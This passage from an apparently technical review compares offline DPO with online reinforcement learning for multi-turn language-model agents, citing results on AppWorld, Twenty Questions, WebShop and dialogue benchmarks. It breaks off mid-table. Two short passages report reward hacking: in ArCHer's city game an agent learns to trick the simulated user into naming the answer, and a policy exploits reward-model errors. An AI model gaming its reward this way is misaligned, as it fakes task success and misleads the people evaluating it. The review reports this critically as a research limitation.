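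Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to score whole messages. Their worst-case bound on the error in the advantage estimate is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large for a token-level critic as for a message-level one, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With $L = 64$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, it is 7.6 times as large. Because these are worst-case bounds, the difference in practice could be much smaller.

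### What ArCHer beat

The other tasks were a version of Twenty Questions with 10 possible items, a game of guessing one of 100 cities from free-form answers, a text adventure about a murder, and WebShop. Most experiments used GPT-2, a model with about 100 million parameters. Judged by the median of three runs, ArCHer did better than the other methods on every task except the text adventure, where it matched the best of them.

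The three methods compared with ArCHer were token-level PPO; filtered behavioral cloning, which imitated the top 10% of recent attempts; and CHAI, which kept its policy frozen and used a critic to choose the best of five candidate messages. None was a DPO variant. All three received new data during training, so the main results don't compare online training with offline training. They suggest that new data alone isn't enough, since filtered cloning improved quickly and then stopped improving, and CHAI often learned faster than ArCHer at first but ended with lower performance.

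Zhou and colleagues claim that ArCHer is about 100 times as sample-efficient as existing on-policy methods. The figure comes from one score threshold on one task, Twenty Questions. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. PPO improved reliably only with at least 1,024 games per update, so ArCHer reached the threshold with about as many games as PPO needed for a single update.

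A score of −17, the threshold in the 100-fold claim, is also easy to beat. In a small offline experiment on Twenty Questions, three methods beat it without any live play during training. Plain imitation of stored games scored −16.8, imitation of the best ones scored −15.4, and an offline version of ArCHer scored −14.1.

The offline version needed safeguards that the online version did not. When Zhou and colleagues used the online policy update on stored games, the score fell to −20, the lowest possible. Nothing stopped the policy from drifting to messages that the stored games did not cover, and the critic's estimates for those messages were unreliable. During online training, the agent tries such messages, and the replies correct the critic's estimates. This is one of the paper's better arguments for live interaction, but it applies to methods that use a critic and not directly to DPO.

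Reusing old games was also important. On the city game, learning was unstable when the buffer held only the 48 most recent attempts, and steadier with larger buffers. ArCHer's best results therefore came from a mixture of old and new data, which suggests that fresher data isn't always better.

The 10-item version of Twenty Questions tests whether an agent can find a strategy that its earlier data lacked. The starting policy had learned from games with all 157 items, which require a quite different search strategy. In one published game, the trained agent rules out living things, machines, tools and clothing, then asks about furniture and guesses "chair" with its seventh question. Zhou and colleagues call this near-optimal binary search, but four well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to tell ten items apart.

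This was also the only task where they tried a larger model, Mistral-7B. It learned much faster than GPT-2 and needed no initial imitation training. But both agents in that test used ArCHer, so the test shows that ArCHer works with a 7B model, but not whether it would still beat PPO or filtered cloning at that size.

Exploration also led to bad behavior. In the city game, the agent learned to trick the simulated user into naming the city. Zhou and colleagues then replaced any answer that contained the name with a refusal. Even so, in one printed game the trained agent repeats a garbled question about Taipei within a single message, and the simulated user replies "Yes". A reward earned in live conversation measures the actual goal only if the user can't be fooled. Real people would be harder to fool in this way, but ArCHer still needs thousands of interactions, and Zhou and colleagues expect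 only about 100 to be available with human users.

### LOOP and DPO on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues compared DPO variants with reinforcement learning on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated apps. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with each method and evaluated the results on the same test tasks. The reinforcement learning runs used 24 scenarios with three variations each. During training, the agent had up to 40 turns to finish a task, and the reward was the share of the task's unit tests that passed. In the final evaluation, a task counts as solved only if every unit test passes.

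The normal test has 168 tasks. The challenge test has 417, which need longer sequences of actions and include apps absent from training. The first two results columns in the table show the best training run of each method, averaged over five evaluations. For some methods, Chen and colleagues also report an average over three training runs.

| Training method | Normal test, best run | Challenge test, best run | Normal test, average of three runs |
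|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 21.0% | – |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 47.9% | 26.4% | – |
| Expert iteration | 58.3% | 32.8% | – |
| DPO with tree search | 57.0% | 31.8% | – |
| DMPO | 59.0% | 36.3% | – |
| PPO with a learned critic | 50.8% | 26.4% | – |
| RLOO (leave-one-out baseline, one update per batch) | 57.2% | 36.7% | 56.3% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% | 58.0% |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 59.0% | 42.7% | 60.2% |
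| LOOP, trajectory level | 53.3% | 27.7% | 48.9% |
| LOOP, turn level | 64.1% | 40.8% | 61.7% |
| LOOP, token level | 71.3% | 45.7% | 66.4% |
| LOOP, token level, with GRPO's normalisation | 61.9% | 39.8% | 59.6% |

Token-level LOOP beat DMPO by 12.3 points on the normal test, but both methods were online and used different losses, so the result does not measure how offline DPO performs. To train DMPO, Chen and colleagues had the current policy make two attempts at each task and formed a pair if the rewards differed by enough. They refreshed the reference policy after every iteration and kept no store of old pairs. In the terms used here, this is a form of online DPO.

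DPO with tree search, a simplified version of an earlier system called Agent Q, is closer to an offline method. At a chosen point in an attempt, the model proposes two next actions, plays one of them out to the end and passes the result back up the tree. After up to 30 such steps, the method forms pairs of better and worse actions and stores them permanently. Chen and colleagues tried only this stored version because live attempts took so many resources. It scored 14.3 points lower than LOOP, but it also differs from LOOP in its loss, in how it explores and in comparing single actions instead of whole attempts, so the gap can't be attributed to stored data alone.

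The reinforcement learning methods' scores on the normal test also vary widely, from 50.8% to 71.3%, and only three of the eight methods beat DMPO. GRPO without the drift penalty tied with DMPO exactly. Comparing only GRPO and DMPO would suggest that the choice of loss hardly matters, much as Lanchantin and colleagues found on single-turn tasks.

Reinforcement learning compares better with DMPO on the challenge test, where six of the eight methods beat it. GRPO without the drift penalty led DMPO by 6.4 points, after tying with it on the normal test. GRPO's three-run average on the challenge test was lower, at 39.3%, which would cut the lead to 3.0 points. The result suggests that reinforcement learning may carry over better to unfamiliar apps, but DMPO's score comes from a single training run, and nobody knows how much a second run would have differed.

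The same caution applies to LOOP's headline score. LOOP averaged 66.4% over three runs, 4.9 points below its best, and there is no DMPO average for comparison. LOOP is probably the better method in this setup, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Why the token-level version won

The three versions of LOOP use the same attempts and the same leave-one-out advantages, one for each whole attempt. They differ in the unit at which PPO's clip applies.

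Suppose a trajectory has ten turns of 100 tokens each, and an update makes every token 0.1% more probable. The ratio for each token is 1.001, well below a limit of 1.2. The ratio for a turn is the product of its tokens' ratios, 1.001 to the power of 100, or about 1.11, which is still below the limit. The ratio for the whole trajectory is 1.001 to the power of 1,000, or about 2.7. If the trajectory was good, the trajectory-level version now gets no gradient from any of the 1,000 tokens, although none of them has changed much.

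In practice, Chen and colleagues found frequent clipping and less stable training in the trajectory-level and turn-level versions. The trajectory-level version sometimes diverged before reaching its peak, and its three runs had a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

RLOO makes one update per batch and never needs clipping. LOOP makes several, so its later updates train on data that is slightly out of date. With whole-trajectory clipping, these extra updates lowered the average score to 48.9%, compared with 56.3% for RLOO. With token-level clipping, they raised it to about ten points above RLOO's.

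That advantage also depended on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When Chen and colleagues added it, token-level LOOP dropped to an average of 59.6%, about the same as GRPO with one update per batch and no drift penalty. They suspect this happened because the division gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all the attempts have the same outcome.

The strongest method in the table has no critic and does not assign credit to individual turns. PPO with a learned critic, which estimates an advantage for every token, did worst of the reinforcement learning methods. This is evidence against the view that long tasks need fine-grained credit, at least with the critic that Chen and colleagues built. They attached it to the policy to save memory, and they say it needed more tuning than they gave it.

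AppWorld also has no user who can answer a clarifying question or change the request, since the agent exchanges messages with a Python interpreter. Chen and colleagues list the missing user and the lack of random failures among the benchmark's limits. LOOP's lead over DMPO therefore can't come from the difficulty that a varied human user creates for multi-turn DPO, because nearly all of that difficulty is absent from AppWorld.

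### AppWorld in 2026

AppWorld scores have risen a long way since LOOP. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with CANOPY, a variant of GRPO. The trained model topped the public leaderboard in February 2026, with 86.9% on the normal test and 67.6% on the challenge test. Averaged over four evaluation runs, it scored 83.2% and 66.1%, compared with 32.4% and 19.7% for the same model before this training.

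Part of the increase comes from higher limits at test time. CANOPY trained with 50 turns per task, while the leaderboard agent had 100 turns and almost twice as much text to work with. Under the training limits, the averages were 79.5% and 54.6%.

CANOPY's main idea concerns groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the reward is all-or-nothing, a group of $n$ attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

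$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 5% success rate on a hard task, its chance of succeeding at least once is 34% in eight attempts and 81% in 32. Pu and colleagues used 32 attempts per task. They argue that earlier studies judged hard tasks useless for training because those studies made too few attempts at each task to see the occasional success.

Pu and colleagues retrained the model with one setting changed at a time and measured the loss on the normal test. Several of their findings contradict the LOOP study.

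| Design choice | Chen and colleagues | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Several updates on each batch | Helped, with token-level clipping and no normalisation | Taking two updates instead of one cost 17.4 points |
| The hardest training tasks | Left out, because they hurt performance | Leaving them out cost 6.0 points |
| A penalty for drifting from the original model | Removing it from GRPO gained 1.0 point | Removing it cost 7.0 points |
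| Partial credit for passing some of the tests | Used throughout | Using it cost 1.8 points |

Using a group size of eight instead of 32 lowered performance by 16.4 points, though it also meant a quarter as many attempts in total. Each of these figures comes from one training run, and Chen and colleagues found enough variation between runs that the smallest could easily be noise, but the larger ones are hard to dismiss. The details of an online method can make a bigger difference than the 12.3 points between LOOP and DMPO, and a detail that helps in one setup can hurt in another.

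Pu and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning gave the model new abilities. The trained model solved 86.9% of the normal tasks in its single leaderboard run, while the original model solved only 58.9% of them at least once in four attempts. The difference is large, but four attempts are few. Chen and colleagues, using a model that solved 39.2% of the normal test on average, needed many more attempts to find successes on nearly all of their training tasks. Sampling more from the original Qwen3-14B would probably have narrowed the gap, though it may not have closed it.

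None of this newer work settles how DPO compares with online reinforcement learning. Pu and colleagues collect results for ten trained agents, whose descriptions mention reinforcement learning, supervised training and mixtures of the two, but not DPO. The 2025 table is still the best available comparison of LOOP with a DPO method on AppWorld, but its base model is older and later agents have exceeded its scores.

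The list includes a strong result for training without live interaction. ESAT, an agent built on the same Qwen3-14B model as CANOPY, reached 75.2% on the normal test and 58.5% on the challenge test. According to Pu and colleagues, its developers generated tasks, had a teacher model solve them, and simulated the apps' responses without ever running AppWorld. ESAT then learned by imitation. It scored 8.0 points below CANOPY's four-run average on the normal test, but it beats CANOPY on the challenge test when CANOPY is limited to its training allowance. Only ESAT had a teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live interaction. It does show that imitation can achieve higher scores on AppWorld than the 47.9% from rejection fine-tuning suggested.

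A stronger model can perform about as well as CANOPY through prompting alone, with no training on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as a plain agent, scored 83.9% on the normal test. The practical benefit of CANOPY is that it reaches about that level with a model small enough for many organisations to run themselves.

### Critics, GRPO and credit for single steps

PPO, which uses a learned critic, did poorly in the LOOP study, but later results for learned critics in agent training are more mixed. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares five online methods on WebShop, ALFWorld and AppWorld, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The table gives success rates.

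| Method | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | ALFWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 51.5% | 54.4% | 68.7% | 80.4% | 19.1% |
| RLOO | 52.1% | 69.7% | 65.7% | 75.5% | 24.8% |
| GRPO | 56.8% | 72.8% | 66.1% | 77.6% | 24.8% |
| GiGPO | 67.4% | 86.7% | 75.2% | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| G2PO | 71.2% | 95.0% | 78.3% | 96.9% | 27.6% |

GRPO beat PPO by 18.4 points on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model. With the 7B model, PPO was ahead on WebShop and ALFWorld, but by less than the variation between runs. GRPO led again on AppWorld. PPO's 1.5B result on ALFWorld, including its standard deviation of 3.1, is identical to the one in *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training*, so the two papers probably report the same set of runs and should not count as separate evidence.

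GRPO's scores on AppWorld vary so widely that the method's name alone is little guide to performance. A 14B model trained with GRPO solved 24.8% of tasks in this study, and a 32B model from the same family solved 58.0% in the LOOP study. CANOPY, also a form of GRPO, reached 86.9% with a newer 14B model.

The largest gains in the table come from methods that assign credit to single steps without a learned critic. GiGPO compares the actions that different attempts took from the same state. Wang and colleagues' G2PO joins all the attempts at a task into one graph. Each distinct page or observation is a node, and each action links two nodes. A node's value is the average final reward of the attempts that passed through it, discounted by distance from the end.

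Suppose five of eight attempts at a WebShop task reach the same product page, and three of the five succeed. Ignoring the discount, the page has a value of 0.6. Four of the five then select the right size, and three of those succeed, so the next page has a value of 0.75. Selecting the size therefore raises the value by 0.15, and all four attempts receive credit for it, including the one that later failed. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every action in that failed attempt, including the good ones.

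G2PO standardises these gains across all steps in the graph. It also compares actions from the same node, as GiGPO does, and keeps GRPO's advantage estimate for the whole attempt. With the 1.5B model, it beat GRPO by 22.2 points on ALFWorld and 14.4 on WebShop. Building the graph added about one second to each training step.

This is better evidence for turn-level credit than anything in the LOOP study, because every method used the same hyperparameters and GRPO is a direct control. The gain on AppWorld was much smaller, at 2.8 points. Shop pages and household scenes often recur word for word, whereas the output of an agent's own Python code probably does so less often, which leaves fewer attempts to average at each node.

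ArCHer suggests that learned critics may do better if they score whole messages. In the LOOP study, Chen and colleagues found that training soon diverged when their token-level critic learned partly from its own later predictions, and was most stable when the critic used only the final result. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues' message-level critic in ArCHer learned reliably from its own predictions and failed to improve steadily when it used only final results. Errors can build up over at most 20 steps in a 20-question game, but over thousands of tokens in an AppWorld attempt. However, the tasks and models were very different, and the LOOP study did not include ArCHer.

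Conversation would be a harder test for G2PO because its main experiments group two observations only if their text matches exactly. If a user worded the same answer in two ways, this rule would create two nodes instead of one. Wang and colleagues point out that developers could group observations by similarity instead. They tried this on a noisy version of ALFWorld, but the agent doesn't talk to a user there either.

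## The case for preference learning on the model's own conversations

A third position is that the source of the conversations matters more than the choice of loss. Its supporters think offline DPO falls short mainly because stored conversations differ from the ones the model would have. If so, training on preference pairs drawn from the model's own conversations should bring most of the benefit of online reinforcement learning, without a critic. Most of the dialogue evidence supports this view, but the experiments usually changed something else along with the data, and one direct test favours GRPO.

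Online DPO is the simplest version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a form in which a reward model scores several new responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the preference pair. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO matched GRPO on single-turn tasks. The on-policy DMPO runs on AppWorld belong to the same family of methods.

### Stale histories

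Developers often treat everything before the last message in a conversation as a fixed prompt and train only the last reply. The model then learns to continue conversations that another model began. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regressing the Relative Future* that this mismatch between the source of the history and the current policy, called covariate shift, holds back single-turn methods in dialogue.

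Suppose the assistant in the logs always asks for missing details in its first message, while the model being trained tends to guess. The model learns from the logs what to do once it has the details. When it guesses in use, it has to write its second message without them, which it was never trained to do.

The survey by Li and colleagues cites two broad benchmarks on which ordinary preference training often did little to improve multi-turn conversation or made it worse.

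### How REFUEL learns from a pair

Gao and colleagues' algorithm, REFUEL, builds each pair by branching a single conversation. The current policy holds a whole conversation with a simulated user. REFUEL then picks one turn at random, goes back to the point just before it, and has the policy write another reply. The policy and the simulated user carry on from that reply until the new conversation has as many turns as the original.

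A reward model scores the two complete conversations. They share everything up to the chosen turn, so the difference between their scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of how much better one reply was than the other, including everything it led to. REFUEL trains the policy to match that difference:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\pi_k(a \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid h)}{\pi_k(a' \mid h)}\right] - \big[R(\tau) - R(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

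Here $h$ is the shared history, $a$ and $a'$ are the two replies, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the finished conversations. The policy $\pi_k$ produced them, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the policy responds to a difference in reward. The derivation follows DPO's, except that expected future reward replaces the reward for a single answer and the latest policy replaces the frozen reference policy.

In the tribe function example from ColBench, the assistant's second message in the original conversation asks about tribes that already have recognition, and the conversation scores 0.8. In the branch, that message asks about the output format instead, and the conversation scores 0.3. With $\eta = 2$, the loss reaches zero when the gap between the two log-ratios is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.0.

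Before the update, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Suppose training makes the useful question 1.35 times as probable and the formatting question 0.74 times as probable. The log-ratios are then about +0.3 and −0.3, and the loss is (0.6/2 − 0.5)² = 0.04. If the gap between the log-ratios overshoots to 1.4, the loss is 0.04 again, and the next update narrows the gap.

DPO would keep widening the gap, because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. It would also treat a pair scored 0.52 and 0.50 the same as a pair scored 0.8 and 0.3, whereas REFUEL's target gap for the first pair would be only 0.04.

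The loss contains only the two replies at the branching point, so it assigns credit to a single turn. It also works when the user is unpredictable, because a squared loss fits the average difference, which is what REFUEL needs. Xiong and colleagues showed that multi-turn DPO on whole conversations lacks this property.

REFUEL generates extra conversation instead of using a critic. Gao and colleagues chose the length of each conversation uniformly at random from one to five turns, then chose the branching turn uniformly from the turns in that conversation. On average, the policy writes five replies for each pair, but the loss uses only two of them.

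Gao and colleagues also prove that, if the regression is accurate, REFUEL does about as well as any policy whose conversations the training data cover. They don't expect it to match the best possible policy, because methods of this kind do not explore strategically. Training on the model's own conversations corrects mistakes it already makes, but may not lead it to strategies it hasn't tried.

### Separating fresh replies from fresh histories

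In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on opening prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulated the user and was instructed to ask the next question at each turn. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored each finished conversation. REFUEL ran for two rounds, each with about 64,000 pairs.

In the test, the trained models held five-turn conversations from 500 new prompts, and GPT-4 compared these with the untrained model's conversations. A 50% win rate therefore means no improvement.

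The baselines used the DPO, RLOO and REBEL losses, and Gao and colleagues ran each loss on four kinds of data. REBEL, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, applies REFUEL's regression to single replies. The table gives win rates averaged over the five turns. REFUEL's first round is in the REBEL column because it uses the same form of loss.

| Histories | Replies | Turns trained | RLOO | DPO | REBEL |
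|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the logs | From the logs | Last only | 46.4% | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| From the logs | From the policy | Last only | 44.3% | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| From the policy | From the policy | Last only | 48.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| From the logs | From the policy | Any | 50.2% | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| From the policy | From the policy | Any | – | – | 56.3% (REFUEL) |

Training on logged histories and logged replies made the model worse with all three losses (DPO, REBEL and RLOO). Replacing only the replies with the policy's own raised the average by 5.9 points for DPO and 4.8 for REBEL, but lowered it by 2.1 for RLOO. Replacing the histories as well added 2.0 points for DPO, 2.7 for REBEL and 3.7 for RLOO. With logged histories, training on any turn instead of the last one also helped with all three losses.

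When both methods trained on any turn, REFUEL's win rate was 2.1 points higher than that of the REBEL run with logged histories. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. None of the differences due to histories is convincing alone, though all are in the same direction.

The results by turn are more revealing.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
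|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.8% | 57.8% | 52.4% | 55.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| DPO, last turn, all from the logs | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| DPO, last turn, policy's replies | 56.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 48.8% |
| DPO, last turn, policy's replies and histories | 56.8% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
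| DPO, any turn, policy's replies | 57.4% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| REBEL, last turn, all from the logs | 51.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 48.4% | 42.2% |
| REBEL, last turn, policy's replies | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| REBEL, last turn, policy's replies and histories | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REBEL, any turn, policy's replies | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
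| REFUEL, first round | 54.6% | 53.6% | 57.8% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

With DPO, training on the policy's own replies added 5.0 points at the first turn, and also training on its own conversation histories added only 0.6 more. At the fifth turn, the replies added 2.0 points and the histories another 3.6. With REBEL, adding the histories lowered the score by 4.8 points at the first turn but raised it by 9.4 at the fifth. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, since the policy's earlier replies are part of the context at later turns but not at the first.

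However, the switch to the policy's own histories also changed the length of the training conversations. Of the conversations with logged histories and new replies, 54% had one turn and only about 3% had five. The simulator produced equal shares of each length, so the model trained on roughly six times as many five-turn conversations. Some of the gain in later turns may come from this extra training on long conversations. The evidence for fresh replies is clearer, since the run on logs alone did worse despite having about three times as much data, although its $\beta$ for DPO was also ten times larger.

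None of these DPO baselines applies multi-turn DPO to whole stored trajectories. The only fully offline version trains only the last reply. Its poor results show that this common shortcut is weak, but we can't tell from them how the method that Zhou and colleagues used on ColBench would have done. Gao and colleagues also left out PPO because its value network would have taken too much memory.

In its first round, REFUEL trained on pairs that the starting model had produced before any update, which by a strict definition is offline training on the model's own conversations. The second round, with newly collected pairs, raised the average only from 56.3% to 56.6%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using the model's own conversations than for refreshing them as it learns. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies this offline approach to research agents. An imitation-trained model attempts each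 task several times, its best and worst attempts form about 21,000 pairs, and DPO then trains the model on them with no further live interaction.

Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8B model beat the 70B model in long conversations. The 8B model led by 3 to 4 points at the fourth and fifth turns, but the 70B model led by about 15 points at the first turn and by 4.6 points on average.

### When the questions are already written

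A separate experiment replaced the simulated user with the datasets' own questions, asked in their original order regardless of the policy's answers. The policy still had to continue from its own earlier answers, so covariate shift could still arise. Gao and colleagues collected new pairs in batches of 32, which kept the data much closer to the current policy than in the main experiment.

They tested REFUEL, but not DPO, this way on UltraInteract and on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with human questions. The table gives win rates against the untrained model, again with GPT-4 as judge.

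| Method | Anthropic HH | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last turn, logged histories | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| REBEL, last turn, policy's histories | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| REBEL, any turn, logged histories | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| REFUEL | 82.8% | 79.6% |

Training on the policy's own histories improved last-turn REBEL by 0.6 points on one dataset and 3.0 on the other. REFUEL beat the best REBEL run by 2.6 points on Anthropic HH and 6.2 on UltraInteract. The REBEL run that trained on any turn from logged histories collapsed on UltraInteract, as did the matching RLOO run, which scored 33.3%. The cause is unclear. A 45-point lead over a failed run is a poor measure of how much fresh histories help.

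### Judging the whole conversation

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces MTPO, an algorithm that also learns from pairs of the policy's own conversations but keeps a critic. The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model, trained beforehand on stored comparisons, estimates the probability that one is better than the other. The critic uses this estimate to assign credit to each message, and a policy gradient updates the model. In theory, the process leads to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

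The experiments used Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student who may learn best through discussion, lectures or hands-on work. The models had 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The single-turn baselines learned from comparisons between two replies to the same conversation history. Another baseline, multi-turn RLHF, learned a reward for the whole conversation.

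With Gemini Ultra as judge, a variant of MTPO won 86% of comparisons against multi-turn RLHF and about 94% against a single-turn baseline when using the 3B model. With the 770M model, it won 71% and 72%, respectively. Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences used for training, so the test measures how well each method learned them.

One single-turn baseline resembles REFUEL in that it continued the conversation from both replies and compared the endings. MTPO's variant still won 63% of comparisons with it, as judged by a smaller model. Shani and colleagues point out that such estimates become biased once the policy changes. REFUEL can correct for this by collecting new branches in each round, but this baseline learned from comparisons made in advance.

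In a car-selling game, where the sale price gives a true reward, MTPO learned only from comparisons and scored almost as well (57.1) as reinforcement learning on the price itself (58.4). The main experiments support judging whole conversations rather than single turns. They did not include an offline DPO run, so they don't show whether training on fresh conversations is better than training on stored ones.

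### A DPO loss inside reinforcement learning

The DPO loss can also supply the credit while a policy gradient does the training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, call this combination iStar. The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and successes and failures form pairs. The multi-turn DPO loss then trains a second language model on those pairs. That model scores each step by how much more probable it makes the action than the policy that took it:

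$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the scoring model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest copy of the policy. The formula is close to the SWEET-RL critic's, but the scoring model is continually trained on new attempts and is not given a reference solution. Liu and colleagues standardise the step scores across all attempts at a task and add them to the usual GRPO or RLOO advantage. If a successful attempt has an advantage of +1.0, a useful step scored +0.9 gets +1.9 and a wasted step scored −0.8 gets +0.2.

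The table gives success rates over three training runs with 7B models. In the VisualSokoban puzzle, the agent sees a picture of a room and pushes boxes onto targets.

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar improved on RLOO, the direct control, by 9.1 and 5.4 points. Its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain over RLOO also depended on the weight given to the step scores. In single runs on WebShop, iStar reached 89.1% with a weight of 1.0, but 79.7% with 0.5 and 78.1% with 2.0. RLOO alone reached 76.6%.

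Liu and colleagues then compared iStar with DPO in SOTOPIA, where two agents with private goals converse and GPT-4o scores each from 0 to 10 on how far it achieves its goal. In all the runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct talked to a copy of itself.

| Method | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Offline multi-turn DPO | 6.40 | 8.29 |
| Online multi-turn DPO | 6.68 | 8.46 |
| GRPO | 7.92 | 9.12 |
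| GRPO with iStar | 8.06 | 9.20 |

The results on the hard scenarios fit poorly with the third position. Replacing pairs from an earlier dataset with fresh ones improved DPO by only 0.28 points, while GRPO beat online DPO by 1.24. The DPO runs began with imitation training and the GRPO runs did not, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much the DPO results varied between runs. These limitations make the size of GRPO's lead uncertain, but neither obviously explains why it led.

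iStar's own contribution was modest in this comparison. Liu and colleagues describe the gain over GRPO as 14%, but it is 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2%. Their "48%" gain with GPT-4o as the partner is likewise 0.48 points, or about 7%.

Still, iStar shows that the DPO loss works on fresh data as part of reinforcement learning. *DRIFT* (2026) instead uses a loss like that of supervised training to optimize the reinforcement learning objective. It matched or beat multi-turn reinforcement learning baselines on most of its benchmarks.

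### The simulator and the reward model

These methods drop the critic, but errors can still come from the replies to the model's new messages and from the judgment of the result.

The reward model is a weakness. In the REFUEL experiment on UltraInteract with pre-written questions, last-turn REBEL with logged histories got the highest average reward-model score, 0.93 against REFUEL's 0.87, but GPT-4 preferred REFUEL's conversations by a wide margin. GPT-4's preference isn't a test of correctness either. Gao and colleagues print one REFUEL conversation as an example of concise reasoning, and its first reply converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm.

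Training on fresh responses can make a reward model's errors worse, because the policy keeps finding responses that the model overrates. *CroCo* (2026) offers this explanation for why online DPO did worse than offline DPO with the same reward model. On Danish tasks with a 9B model, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point. This shows that fresh responses do not always help, but it does not establish that the reward model's errors caused the difference. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), online DPO did substantially worse when a weak language model replaced a dedicated reward model. The paper suggests that the judge may need continued training as the policy changes.

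The problem largely disappears when the task's outcome can be checked directly, as on WebShop or with ColBench's unit tests. REFUEL and MTPO are meant for open conversation, which has no such check. Offline DPO still has some of the problem, since someone or something has to rank its stored pairs, but the policy can't exploit that ranking in the same way during training.

The simulator is harder to replace. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises REFUEL for needing two continuations of each conversation history, and states that preferences over long conversations are often impractical to collect. Gao and colleagues call it trivial to return to an earlier point in a conversation, which is true when a language model plays the user but not when a person does. Using pre-written user questions avoids this problem, but the user then never reacts to what the model says, so any clarifying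 question it asks goes unanswered.

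## Which method performs better in dialogue, on familiar and new tasks

Online methods have generally outperformed offline DPO in dialogue, but by widely varying margins. They usually won on new examples of tasks the models had trained on, though not on every task and sometimes by very little. On tasks absent from training, GRPO beat offline DPO in both of the studies below that compared them, but in one study a single game accounts for about half of GRPO's lead.

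### Task success and interactivity

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to work with a user, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, who begins with a vague request. The tasks are writing a document that resembles a target article and solving coding problems and hard mathematics problems. In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model adds steps to convert the text to lower case and remove common words without asking the user, and its final code fails. The trained model first asks which splitting tool the user prefers, and its code passes.

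To reward a question like that, the method has to look past the current turn. For each response, the simulated user and the model continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times, and the response gets the average score of the three conversations:

$$\text{score} = \text{task result} + \text{judged interactivity} - \min(\lambda N,\, 1)$$

A language model judges interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1, $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. On coding tasks $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so a conversation of 1,300 tokens loses 0.65. If the code passes and the judge gives 0.5, the conversation scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.65 = 0.85. If the code fails, the conversation scores −0.15. A question that leads to two such passes and one such failure would average about 0.52.

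For offline DPO, GPT-4o wrote several responses at each turn, and this score determined which were better and worse. Online DPO started from the offline DPO model, and PPO started from a supervised model. Both trained on Llama's own responses. In the table, BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches the target article, and interactivity is scored from 0 to 100.

| Training method | Documents, BLEU | Coding, pass rate | Mathematics, accuracy | Interactivity, documents | Interactivity, coding | Interactivity, mathematics |
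|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46.0 | 22.0 | 44.0 |
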